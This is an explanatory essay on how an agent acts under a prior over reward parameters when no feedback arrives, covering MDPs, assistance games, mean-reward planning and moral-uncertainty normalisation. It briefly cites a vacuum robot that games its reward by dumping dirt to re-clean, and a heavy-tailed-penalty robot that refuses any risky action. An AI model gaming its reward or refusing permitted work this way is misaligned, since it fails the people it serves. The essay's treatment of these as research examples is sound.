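# Acting under a prior over reward parameters when no human feedback can be obtained

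## Choosing actions without knowing exactly what a person wants

An artificial agent, such as a household robot or a program that handles someone's correspondence, usually chooses among its options using a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Its designers have to write that rule, and they easily get it wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. "Proxy reward" is the usual term for a reward function that a designer wrote down and that may differ from what the designer wants.

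An agent that doesn't know exactly what a person wants can hold a probability distribution over many candidate reward functions and try to do well under whichever one matches the person's wishes. Most research on such agents assumes that they will keep learning about the person by asking, watching or being corrected. The problem is harder when the agent can learn nothing more about the person's wishes and has to act on the distribution it already has.

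### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) defines an MDP as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state describes the situation the agent is in. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state.

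An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions with a reward r at each step. The return is the discounted sum of those rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that without discounting, an agent that keeps collecting reward in a task that never ends could have an infinite return, and no policy would then be better than another. If the task stops after a fixed number of steps, γ can be 1 and the return is a plain sum. Since transitions involve chance, the quantity to compare is the expected return, the average over all the trajectories a policy might produce. An optimal policy makes this average as high as possible.

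Someone still has to specify R. A common simplification is to make it a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of an outcome. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines the reward of a whole trajectory ξ as w·φ(ξ), where φ lists the feature values and w lists the weights, which set how much the person cares about each feature. Other authors write θ for the unknown parameters. This symbol is more general because it can also stand for things that are not weights, such as the plan of a house somebody wants built.

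*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the example of a robot that has to get past a rug. To add numbers to this example, suppose the robot is carrying coffee across a living room. The features are whether the coffee arrives, how many squares of rug the robot crosses, and how many moves it makes. The person puts a weight of 10 on the coffee arriving and −1 on each move. The straight route takes four moves and crosses three squares of rug; the detour takes six moves and crosses none. The better route depends on the weight on each rug square, which is 0 for a person who does not mind the robot crossing the rug and, say, −3 for a person who does.

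| Route | Person does not mind (rug weight 0) | Person minds (rug weight −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 6 | −3 |
| Around the rug | 4 | 4 |

The robot in this example knows where the rug is and what each move will do. It has what Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues call a world model, which is an MDP without a reward function. The only thing it doesn't know is one parameter of the person's reward function.

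### Prior and posterior

A prior over the weights is a probability distribution that describes how likely each possible set of weights is before some evidence comes in. The coffee robot might start with a 70% probability that the rug weight is 0 and a 30% probability that it is −3. A prior can also cover a continuous range of weights. In *StROL* (2023), a robot arm carries a cup without knowing whether it should avoid passing over a pitcher, and its designers give it a prior over every value the reward parameters could take.

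Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior, the distribution after the evidence. Each candidate's prior probability gets multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that candidate were true, and the results are then rescaled to sum to one:

P(w | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | w) × P(w)

Suppose the robot sees the person carry a cup across the same room and go around the rug. To compute the likelihood of that choice, the robot needs a model of how people act. Jeon and colleagues use a standard model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that someone picks an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0.5 and the rewards are those in the table, a person who minds the rug takes the detour with probability 0.971, and a person who does not mind takes it with probability 0.269.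 Multiplying by the prior gives 0.3 × 0.971 = 0.291 and 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.188. The posterior probability that the person minds is 0.291 / (0.291 + 0.188), or about 61%, up from 30%.

Whether a probability is a prior or a posterior depends on the date, since one day's posterior is the next day's prior. For an agent that will learn nothing more, the relevant date is when its evidence runs out. If the robot watched the person yesterday and is alone today, the 61% is part of its prior today.

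### What counts as feedback

Strictly, feedback is any observation whose probability depends on the reward weights. If an observation is equally likely under every candidate set of weights, its likelihood cancels out of Bayes' rule and the posterior equals the prior. For example, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot take turns building one of two block shapes, and only the human knows which. Both shapes begin with a single block on the table, so the robot learns nothing about the goal from the human's first move.

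The definition of feedback includes comparisons, demonstrations, spoken instructions, and even a shove that pushes the robot off its path. Jeon and colleagues also count the proxy reward, since what a designer wrote down is evidence about what the designer wanted. They also count the state in which people have left a room, such as shoes that someone has lined up by the door. A robot alone in a house may therefore still be getting feedback from the way its owner arranged things.

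Silence can be feedback too. Jeon and colleagues treat a person standing next to the off switch as choosing between pressing it and leaving it alone, so leaving it alone is some evidence that the robot is behaving acceptably. Silence carries no information only when it would have been just as likely whatever the person wanted, such as when the person is asleep or the connection is down.

An observation can also give information about one weight but not another. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal, the answer may reveal a lot about the rug but nothing about how much reaching the goal is worth. So an agent can have plenty of feedback but none about the weight that matters for its current decision. *Inverse Reward Design* opens with an example in which an engineer designs a robot's reward with grass lawns and dirt paths in mind, and the robot then encounters lava, which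 played no part in its development.

### Four situations an agent can be in

The simplest situation to state is that feedback never comes. The agent has its prior, it acts, and that is the end of it.

In other cases feedback arrives later, at a time the agent does not control. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models this with a human who does nothing until a random moment, then reveals the entire true reward function. The timing does not depend on the agent's actions or the true reward, so the agent learns nothing from waiting. The paper's examples are a driver between fares, who can choose where to wait before knowing where the next passenger is going, and a restaurant that prepares for a range of likely orders before customers arrive.

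Some agents can ask the person what they want, but asking may take up the person's time, try their patience, or delay the task. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), a robot learning how to carry and stack dishes asks its user up to twelve questions, and the user decides how many to answer before letting the robot work unaided.

Finally, the human may be working alongside the agent, and the agent can get feedback from what the human does. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a Minecraft player build a house whose plan only the player can see. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. When the player removes a block from a wall that the assistant has built too high, the assistant gets feedback without asking for it. An agent that cannot ask questions may therefore still get feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues criticize GitHub Copilot, which autocompletes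 code, because it cannot ask what an ambiguous task means, but the programmer's next few lines will often show which meaning was intended.

The main question concerns an agent that never receives feedback, but real agents may rarely be in that position. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the 2016 and 2017 papers, said in an interview with Filan (2021) that people collect their training data, stop, and run the system on a fixed test only in academic settings. In practice, he said, they keep adjusting the system as their goals and the world change.

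That is a fair point about systems, but it is less persuasive about single decisions. A robot sent out to work alone will face choices that nobody is there to see. The person it serves may be out of reach, or, as Turner and colleagues mention, the agent may have gone too far away for anyone to correct it easily. Other decisions are too quick for feedback. A robot arm that has a fifth of a second to choose between dropping the cup and hitting the lamp cannot use a shout that comes a second later. Sometimes the check comes too late, as when a program has already sent the letter. A decision belongs to the no-feedback case when its consequences are settled before any feedback can affect them. If the agent could still correct some of the consequences later, the prospect of feedback should change what it does now, and the situation is the one Turner and colleagues describe.

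### The assistance game

All four situations can be modeled as an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced this model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Many authors treat the two names as synonyms, but Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he uses the original name only for the simplest class of assistance games.

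Formally, it is an MDP with two players, a human and a robot. Each has its own set of actions, and the next state depends on what both of them do. The reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and a parameter θ from a set Θ. At the start, the initial state and θ are drawn from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected return, averaged over θ and all other randomness.

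"Receive" could mislead here, because the robot never observes the reward. The reward counts toward its score, but its policy depends only on past states and actions. If the robot could see the reward, it could infer θ from it, and that would be feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent does see its reward at every step. The reward also reflects what the person wants, so the robot's job is to get coffee made for people who want it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in the 2016 paper that a robot may learn from people's morning behaviour that they desire coffee, but nobody wants the robot to desire coffee itself.

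The same paper defines a two-phase version. In the learning phase the human and the robot take turns acting, and in the deployment phase the robot acts alone. The worked example is a small factory that makes paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. First the human makes two items in any mix. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ, and the human makes two staples when θ is below ⅓, two paperclips when it is above ⅔, and one of each in between. A robot that sees two staples then enters deployment with a uniform posterior from 0 to ⅓.

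Once deployment begins, the human's actions drop out of the problem. The robot may still see many new states, but the transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so none of what it sees is feedback. It is left with choosing π to maximise

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ; θ),

where the average runs over trajectories and over θ drawn from the distribution the robot held when the learning phase ended. That is the no-feedback problem in full, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it reduces to planning for a single averaged reward function.

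### Regret

Researchers measure the harm from not knowing the true reward as regret, which is the return an agent would have earned by acting optimally for that reward minus the return it did earn. If V*(θ) is the best achievable expected return when the parameters are θ, and V^π(θ) is the expected return of policy π, then the regret of π is V*(θ) − V^π(θ), which is never negative. If the coffee robot crosses the rug of a person who minds, its regret is 4 − (−3) = 7. If it goes around for a person who does not mind, its regret is 6 − 4 = 2. Ramachandran and Amir call the same quantity policy loss, and they calculate it for every starting state and then combine the results into one figure.

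The agent cannot compute its own regret without knowing the true θ, so it can only average regret over its prior. Experimenters can often measure regret because they pick θ themselves or can question the person at length. In the dish-stacking study, they counted the robot as ready to work unaided once its regret fell below 0.2. The baseline for regret can also vary. For human and assistant pairs that interact repeatedly, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, measure the shortfall against the best joint policies in hindsight, so it includes losses from the human's poor choices as well as the assistant's.

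A robot can have zero regret without knowing exactly what a person wants. In the office-supplies example, the robot that saw two staples knows only that θ is below ⅓. For any such value, 90 staples are worth more than 60, a mixed batch is worth exactly 50, and 90 paperclips are worth less than 30. Making staples therefore gives the robot zero regret, whatever the exact value of θ.

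## Why an expected-value agent acts on the average reward

Before it saw anyone carry a cup, the coffee robot put a 70% probability on the person not minding about the rug. If it had to act on that belief alone and followed the expected-value rule, it would choose the policy with the highest return averaged over its prior. That policy is the detour, even though the short route is better in the more likely case. Crossing the rug is worth 6 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3, which averages to 3.3, while the detour is worth 4 either way.

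Averaging the rug weight first gives the same answer more quickly. The average is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.9. With that weight in the reward function, crossing three squares of rug reduces the reward by 2.7, so the short route is worth 10 − 4 − 2.7 = 3.3. The robot can therefore plan as if for one person who slightly minds it crossing the rug, even though its prior rules out any such person.

The shortcut of acting on the average reward works for any number of candidate reward functions and for tasks of any length, if no more evidence about the person's wishes will come in.

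### The proof

Take any policy π. Let n^π(s, a) be the expected number of times that an agent following π takes action a in state s, where an occurrence at step t counts as γᵗ instead of 1. If the reward parameters are θ, the policy's expected return is each reward multiplied by how often the agent collects it:

V^π(θ) = Σ n^π(s, a) R(s, a; θ)

The sum runs over all states and actions. The agent doesn't know θ, so it averages over its prior:

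J(π) = E[Σ n^π(s, a) R(s, a; θ)] = Σ n^π(s, a) E[R(s, a; θ)]

The argument depends on the second equality. It holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and because n^π is the same for every θ and so can move outside the average. This is true of n^π because the transition probabilities don't depend on θ, and the agent's actions can't depend on θ when nothing it sees does.

The right-hand side is the expected return of π in an ordinary MDP whose reward function is the mean reward, E[R(s, a; θ)]. This holds for every policy, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also has the highest return averaged over the prior. It also has the lowest expected regret, because expected regret is the average of V*(θ) minus J(π), and the choice of policy does not affect V*(θ).

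Ramachandran and Amir proved in 2007 that planning for the mean reward gives the policy with the least expected loss, for machines that watch an expert and then do the task themselves. Searching for that policy directly had looked difficult. In their proof, they write the rewards as a vector R and the transitions under π as a matrix T^π, so the values of all the states are (I − γT^π)⁻¹R. Each row of the inverse matrix contains the discounted visit counts from one starting state.

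They also treated guessing the reward function as a separate task, in which the best guess depends on how it is scored. The mean minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. An agent that maximises expected return has to plan with the mean. The coffee robot's median rug weight is 0, so if it planned with the median, it would cross the rug and lose 0.7 of expected return.

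Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the result to assistance games in 2016. Their Theorem 2 covers the deployment phase, when the robot works alone, and they describe it as a straightforward extension of the 2007 result. Hadfield-Menell (2021) proves it in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* by noting that the robot's distribution over θ never changes during deployment, so the earlier theorem applies directly.

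According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Choi and Kim objected in 2011 that the optimal policy for the mean reward function may contradict the behaviour the agent learned from. For example, suppose the coffee robot starts with only a 5% probability that the person minds the rug being crossed, and then sees the person go around it. With the same β of 0.5 as before, the probability rises to 16%. Crossing is still worth 4.56 on average, so the robot crosses the rug even though it has just seen the person avoid it.

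The robot in the example crosses because its prior and its model of human error make a slip the more likely explanation, rather than because it averages over reward functions. If it believed that the person never slips, it would discard every reward function under which the detour was a mistake. The detour would then be at least as good as crossing under each remaining reward function, and therefore under their average. The remedy for anyone who dislikes the robot's decision to cross is to change the prior or the model of human error.

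### Paperclips, staples and the average customer

In the office-supplies example, a batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. Since this is linear in θ, the robot only needs the mean of θ to compare its three possible batches.

| Batch | Expected worth | Mean θ = 1/2 | Mean θ = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 90 × (1 − mean θ) | 45 | 75 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 90 × mean θ | 45 | 15 |

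A robot that has seen nothing and holds a uniform prior from 0 to 1 has a mean of 1/2, so it makes the mixed batch. A robot that has seen the human make two staples has a uniform distribution from 0 to ⅓, so it acts exactly as if it knew that θ was 1/6 and makes 90 staples. The best choice changes where a single-item batch is worth 50. Staples are best when the mean is below 4/9, paperclips when it is above 5/9, and the mixed batch in between.

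Planning for the mean reward works better here than planning for a random guess. A robot that drew θ from the uniform prior and planned for that value would make a single-item batch eight times out of nine and average 45.6 instead of 50. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward function "uninformed" if it carries no information about the true reward or the environment. Its example is a reward model that is just a neural network with random weights, which would give an agent an essentially arbitrary objective. The mean reward under the prior is also uninformed, since it is the same whatever the person wants. But no other uninformed reward function does better on average, as long as the person's wishes are unrelated to how the environment works. The paper calls the performance of the best uninformed reward function the "primordial value", which is 50 in this example.

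Because the robot acts on its mean estimate of θ, the person who gives it its last piece of evidence should consider how that evidence will change the mean. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples to paperclips. Counting only the two items the human makes, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make the mixed batch, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, even though that choice maximises the immediate reward only when θ is exactly 0.5.

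### Uncertainty alone does not produce caution

The robot with the uniform prior makes the mixed batch because it has the highest average reward, not to hedge against uncertainty about what its owner prefers. A robot that was certain that θ was 1/2 would make the same batch, because 50 of each comes to 100 items and the other batches have only 90. If the mixed batch were 44 of each, the robot with the uniform prior would make 90 of a single item, which is worth 45 on average against 44, even though the owner may turn out to have almost no use for that item.

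Two priors with the same mean always lead to the same choice, however different their spread. Suppose one robot is sure that θ is 1/6, and another thinks θ is 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6. Both make 90 staples. The first gets a reward of 75, and the second gets either 90 or nothing. The risk doesn't average out if the factory keeps running, because θ is the same every day. After 100 days without feedback, the second robot's staples are worth either 9,000 or nothing in total. The mixed batch would have brought in 5,000 for certain, but the robot chooses staples every day because their expected total is 7,500.

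Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered this problem in their 2017 work on the robot that comes across lava. Their method gives the robot a probability distribution over the weight on lava, which the designer never thought about. They point out in an appendix that maximising expected reward would ignore all the uncertainty in that distribution. If the distribution is centred on zero, for example, the robot treats lava as neutral ground and drives through it whenever that is shorter. They instead used a risk-averse rule in which the robot plans for the worst of a sample of reward functions.

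A defender of the expected-value rule can reply that the rewards already account for how bad each outcome is. If a day without usable supplies would be a disaster for the owner, the reward function should give it a large penalty, and the robot would avoid the gamble without any special rule. I think this is right, but it relies heavily on the reward values being accurate.

 The lava robot is in trouble precisely because nobody gave it a number for lava.

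### Expected information gain

If an agent is unsure of its utility function (reward function, in the terms used here) but expects no future observation to change its beliefs, it will act as if that function were the probability-weighted mixture of all the candidates. It has no reason to wait, since it doesn't expect to know more later. This is true even when the probability is spread over many candidates, so that the entropy of the distribution, a natural measure of the agent's uncertainty, is high. Michael Cohen (2023) therefore argues, in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, that many people focus on the wrong quantity when they expect an agent that is unsure what a person wants to act cautiously until it finds out.

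What should change its behaviour, Cohen argues, is expected information gain. To define it, Cohen compares the agent's beliefs now with the beliefs it will hold m steps later:

expected information gain = E[KL(beliefs at time t + m ‖ beliefs at time t)]

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another and is zero when the two are identical. An agent without feedback has an expected information gain of zero, whether its prior is narrow or wide.

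The proof doesn't apply to an agent that will learn something about θ, because that agent can act differently depending on whether the person turns out to mind the rug. How often it visits each state then depends on θ, so n^π can't be taken outside the average over θ, and the problem no longer reduces to a single reward function.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on Cohen's post. Shah uses the term "utility uncertainty" because it describes the change to the code, which replaces a known reward function with a distribution over reward functions, but he accepts that the uncertainty matters only while there is still information to gain. Another commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* doubted that an uncertain agent would be careful unless some deeper utility function rewarded it for discovering its real one. A reply explained that the agent needs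 no such function, because it can treat its true utility function as a random draw from the prior and try to score well on whichever one was drawn. Whenever evidence is available, finding out which one was drawn helps the agent score better.

Cohen's measure is a better guide to behaviour than entropy, but still a rough one. Suppose the robot that saw two staples expects to learn whether θ is above or below 1/6. Its expected information gain is one bit, yet it will make 90 staples either way. Expecting information gives an agent a reason to act differently only if that information could change its decision, and even then the best response may be to experiment boldly rather than wait.

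Cohen and Shah also discussed how soon an agent runs out of things to learn. Cohen wrote that the expected information gain of an agent following its own policy falls to zero "pretty fast". Shah objected that the theorem Cohen had linked to covers only the limit and gives no rate. Cohen replied that the total gain over all time steps is probably finite, which would make the gain shrink faster than 1/t. That rate would follow if the gain falls steadily, but a finite total also allows rare late bursts of learning.

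Cohen pointed out that, whatever the rate, the agent needs a fairly good idea of the true utility function by the time it stops learning, because it will then act on whatever average it has. Cohen suggested that this might require enough evidence to determine the optimal policy. Shah thought that was too strict, because a household robot doesn't have to find the best possible cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly. Shah worried more about whether anyone can write down a distribution that includes the true utility function, and whether the agent will interpret its observations correctly.

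### When the theorem fails

The theorem fails if the agent can still receive feedback during the task. Under a plan such as "start across the rug and turn back if somebody objects", the agent visits different squares for different people, so no single reward function captures the plan's value. After the last feedback arrives, the theorem applies again, using the posterior mean.

It also fails if the person's wishes are correlated with how the world works. Suppose half of all owners have dark rugs, which a crossing visibly marks one time in ten, and their penalty for a mark is 2. The other half have pale rugs, which a crossing marks five times in ten, and their penalty is 10. A robot working in the dark can't tell which rug it is on. If it multiplies the average penalty for a mark, 6, by the average chance of one, 0.3, it gets 1.8. The true expected penalty for a crossing is 2.6, because the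 owners who mind marks most have the rugs that mark most easily.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a simple example of the same effect, in which a reward and a transition probability both equal an unknown number λ. The expected one-step reward is λ². Under a uniform prior from 0 to 1, λ² averages 1/3, but multiplying the average reward by the average probability gives 1/4. The difference, 1/12, is the variance of λ, so the spread of the prior now affects the decision.

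For a single step, the agent can easily fix this by averaging the product instead of multiplying the averages. Longer tasks are harder because the return is not linear in the transition probabilities. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves its starting state, and its chance of staying at each step is an unknown constant between 0 and 1. With a uniform prior and γ = 0.9, its expected return is 2.56. Planning with the average chance of staying, 1/2, would give 1.82. They also note that finding the policy with the best average return across several fixed transition models is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Uncertainty about rewards alone is much easier to handle because the agent can average the candidate rewards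 once and then solve an ordinary MDP.

The argument also depends on the agent maximising an expected sum of rewards. If it instead maximises its worst-case return, or the return it can be 95% sure of reaching, the spread of its prior will affect what it does. Ramachandran and Amir overlook a version of this point when they state that planning for the mean reward minimises the expected policy loss for every standard way of combining the losses from different starting states. Their proof supports this if the losses are added up, but not if only the largest one counts.

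Suppose a robot serves either Ann or Bob, with equal probability, and may start in the kitchen or the hall. Favouring the right person loses nothing. In the kitchen, favouring Ann loses 1 if the person is Bob, and favouring Bob loses 1.1 if the person is Ann. In the hall, these two losses are swapped. Planning for the mean reward favours Ann in the kitchen and Bob in the hall, so the larger of the kitchen and hall losses is 1 whoever the person is. If the robot favours Ann in both rooms, the larger loss is 1.1 if the person is Bob and zero if the person is Ann, an average of 0.55.

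The proof averages the reward function, whereas Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues uses the mean θ. The two are equivalent when the reward is linear in θ, as it is for paperclips and staples and for any weighted sum of features with unknown weights. But if the reward depends on θ², the agent needs the average of θ², which is larger than the square of the average θ whenever the agent is unsure of θ.

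## How the shape of the prior changes the choice

An expected-value agent chooses the action with the highest mean reward under the prior, and that mean can differ greatly from the reward under the most likely parameter values. The mean depends on how the prior spreads its probability and on how the reward varies with the parameters.

### Skewed, symmetric and heavy-tailed priors

Suppose a cleaning robot can tidy the papers on its owner's desk. Nine owners in ten would be slightly pleased (a weight of +1). The tenth keeps the papers in a deliberate order and would lose a day's work (a weight of −20). The mean weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so the robot leaves the desk alone, although tidying it would probably please the owner. It would tidy the desk if the tenth owner's loss were smaller than 9, or if fewer than one owner in 21 kept the papers in order.

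The same rule that makes this robot look cautious makes it look reckless when the prior is skewed the other way. Suppose nine in ten owners mildly dislike having their furniture rearranged (−1) and one in ten would be delighted (+20). The mean reward is now +1.1, so the robot moves the furniture even though it will probably annoy the owner.

A designer who has no idea what a person wants might give every weight a uniform prior from −1 to 1. Each weight then has a mean of zero, so every policy has an expected return of zero, and something arbitrary, such as the order in which the program lists its actions, will break the tie. If the designer fixes just one weight, say 10 for delivering coffee, the robot will try to deliver coffee without regard for anything else in the house.

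Symmetric uncertainty about a proxy reward cancels out in the same way. Suppose a factory's proxy reward counts straight metal pieces, but its owner wants nails. The designers suspect the proxy is wrong and give every possible error the same probability as its mirror image. The errors then average to zero, and the agent maximises the proxy as if it were known to be correct. Here, the mirror image of the owner's true reward is twice the number of straight metal pieces minus the number of nails. Hardly anyone wants that, so a prior that treats the two rewards as equally likely is less neutral than it seems.

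Rare, extreme values can also dominate the mean. Suppose the penalty for breaking an unfamiliar object is at least 1, and the probability that it exceeds x is x^(−1.1). Half of these objects have a penalty below 1.9, but the mean penalty is 11. The worst 1% of cases account for 66% of that mean, and the worst one in a million account for 28%. A robot that estimates the mean from 1,000 random draws has a 37% chance of drawing none of the worst 0.1% of cases, which account for over half of the mean.

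With a slightly heavier tail, where the probability of exceeding x is 1/x, the mean is infinite. The robot will then refuse any action with any chance of breaking such an object. Its designers could cap the penalty at M, which makes the mean 1 + ln M. But the mean is then 7.9 for a cap of a thousand and 14.8 for a cap of a million, so the choice of cap may determine what the robot does. If a weight has tails this heavy in both directions, its mean is undefined and the expected-value rule gives no answer.

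Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a tiny probability of a large enough gain or loss can always outweigh a moderate one that is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes two standard ways to avoid this. One is to ignore very small probabilities, but any threshold is arbitrary, and risks that an agent ignores one at a time can add up. The other is to bound the reward. That makes an agent extremely averse to risk near the upper bound, where it may prefer some chance of saving n lives to a very slightly smaller chance of saving any larger number. According to the entry, a bound is easier to defend for one person's interests, since most goods matter less to people who already have plenty. That favours bounded rewards for an agent that serves a single person.

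### Mean, median or percentile

The agent always maximises the mean reward, but it doesn't always need the mean of the unknown parameter to do so. For example, suppose a heating controller must choose one setting for a person whose preferred temperature is 19 degrees with probability 0.6 and 23 degrees with probability 0.4. The best setting depends on how the reward falls as the room gets further from the preferred temperature.

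| Cost when the room is d degrees off | Best setting | What the controller needs from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| d² | 20.6 | Mean |
| d | 19 | Median |
| 9d if too warm, d if too cold | 19 | 10th percentile |
| d if too warm, 9d if too cold | 23 | 90th percentile |
| 0 within half a degree, otherwise 1 | About 19 | Most likely value |

With squared error, the loss from setting a is (a − θ)² = a² − 2aθ + θ². The last term doesn't depend on the setting, so the controller needs only the mean of θ to choose. It picks that mean, 20.6, even though nobody prefers it, because squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately. The expected loss is 3.84, compared with 6.4 for 19.

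With absolute error, each degree the controller raises the setting above 19 makes the room one degree worse in the 60% case and one degree better in the 40% case, so it stays at 19. The expected error there is 1.6, compared with 1.92 at 20.6.

The percentiles come from the same kind of comparison. If each degree of overshoot is nine times as bad as a degree of undershoot, raising the setting slightly adds 9 units of loss per degree when the person prefers a cooler temperature and removes 1 unit per degree when they prefer a warmer one. The expected increase and decrease are equal when there is a 10% probability that the preferred temperature is below the setting.

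The spread of the prior now matters, even if the mean of θ stays the same. Uniform priors from 18 to 24 degrees and from 16 to 26 degrees both have a mean of 21, but their 10th percentiles are 18.6 and 17. An agent that averages θ before planning would choose 21 in both cases and overheat the room.

### Candidates measured in different units

Averaging candidate rewards only makes sense if they share a unit. If one candidate has a probability of 0.99 and rewards around 1, and another has a probability of 0.01 and rewards around 1,000, the first contributes about 0.99 to the average and the second about 10. The agent will then mostly optimize for the second candidate, even though it is almost certainly wrong.

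A person who really has 1,000 times as much at stake may deserve 1,000 times the influence. But the difference in scale can also be arbitrary. Multiplying a reward function by any positive number leaves its optimal policy unchanged, so two designers could describe the same wishes with numbers a thousand times apart. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of one moral theory that counts in "utils" and another that counts in "micro-utils", so the second gets a million times more influence for no good reason.

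The coffee robot doesn't have this problem. Each move carries the same penalty under both of its candidate reward functions, so a rug weight of −3 means that crossing one square of rug is as bad as making three extra moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the "common ground" approach and notes that its scope is limited. A unit of welfare can serve as the common measure for two theories that both value welfare, but utilitarianism and Kantian ethics may have nothing suitable in common.

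Philosophers have studied this problem most closely for people who don't know which moral theory is right. Such a person can weight each theory's verdicts by the probability that the theory is true, but first has to put the theories on one scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) compare ways of doing this in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They aim for "equal say", meaning that equally probable theories should have the same influence on decisions.

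Range normalisation rescales theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same in each. This gives too much influence to theories that sort all options into two groups. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying. After range normalisation, the lie is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so Sophie has to tell the truth.

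Variance normalisation rescales each theory's scores so that every theory has the same variance across the options. A theory therefore can't gain influence just by sorting the options into two groups with very different scores. To justify this, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord treat a theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. Theories that score every option equally have no influence, and they lie on a straight line in that space. The ordinary distance from a theory to that line is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so theories at equal distances have equal variance. Measuring distance by the largest coordinate difference alone gives range normalisation instead. A second argument, based on how much a theory gains from a tiny increase in its probability, also leads to variance normalisation.

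Variance can also distort the choice, because someone has to decide which options to include in the calculation and how heavily to weight them. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. The agents divided their belief between utilitarianism, which counts everyone harmed, and a deontological theory, which counts only harm the agent causes. The researchers then added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory. It is never the best action under either theory, but adding it made the agents let the trolley run on in many cases where they had previously diverted it.

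The scores in that experiment show why. In a single decision with ten people on the track and no doomsday option, variance normalisation diverts the trolley if utilitarianism has a probability above 50%. Adding the doomsday option raises this threshold to 77%, because it spreads out the utilitarian scores much more than the deontological ones, so the difference between one death and ten becomes small after rescaling. Range normalisation doesn't avoid this problem, since it gives almost the same threshold in this example.

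The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong nevertheless judges that range normalisation has better formal properties. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes joint work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, Armstrong shows that listing the same policy twice can change the result under variance normalisation but not under range normalisation. The result under variance normalisation can also depend on facts that make no difference to any candidate's reward, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. A commenter suggested giving one dollar the same value under every candidate. That ties the scale to choices the agent may face, but it works badly for a candidate that assigns no value to money, so the commenter proposed using a broad basket of resources instead.

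Normalising within each decision also discards information about stakes. For the coffee robot, crossing the rug is better by 2 if the person doesn't mind, and the detour is better by 7 if the person does. If both differences are rescaled to 1, the robot chooses the route that is better in the more probable case. There is a 70% probability that the person doesn't mind, so the robot crosses the rug, whereas on the original numbers it took the detour. With only two options, normalising by range and normalising by variance both produce this reversal.

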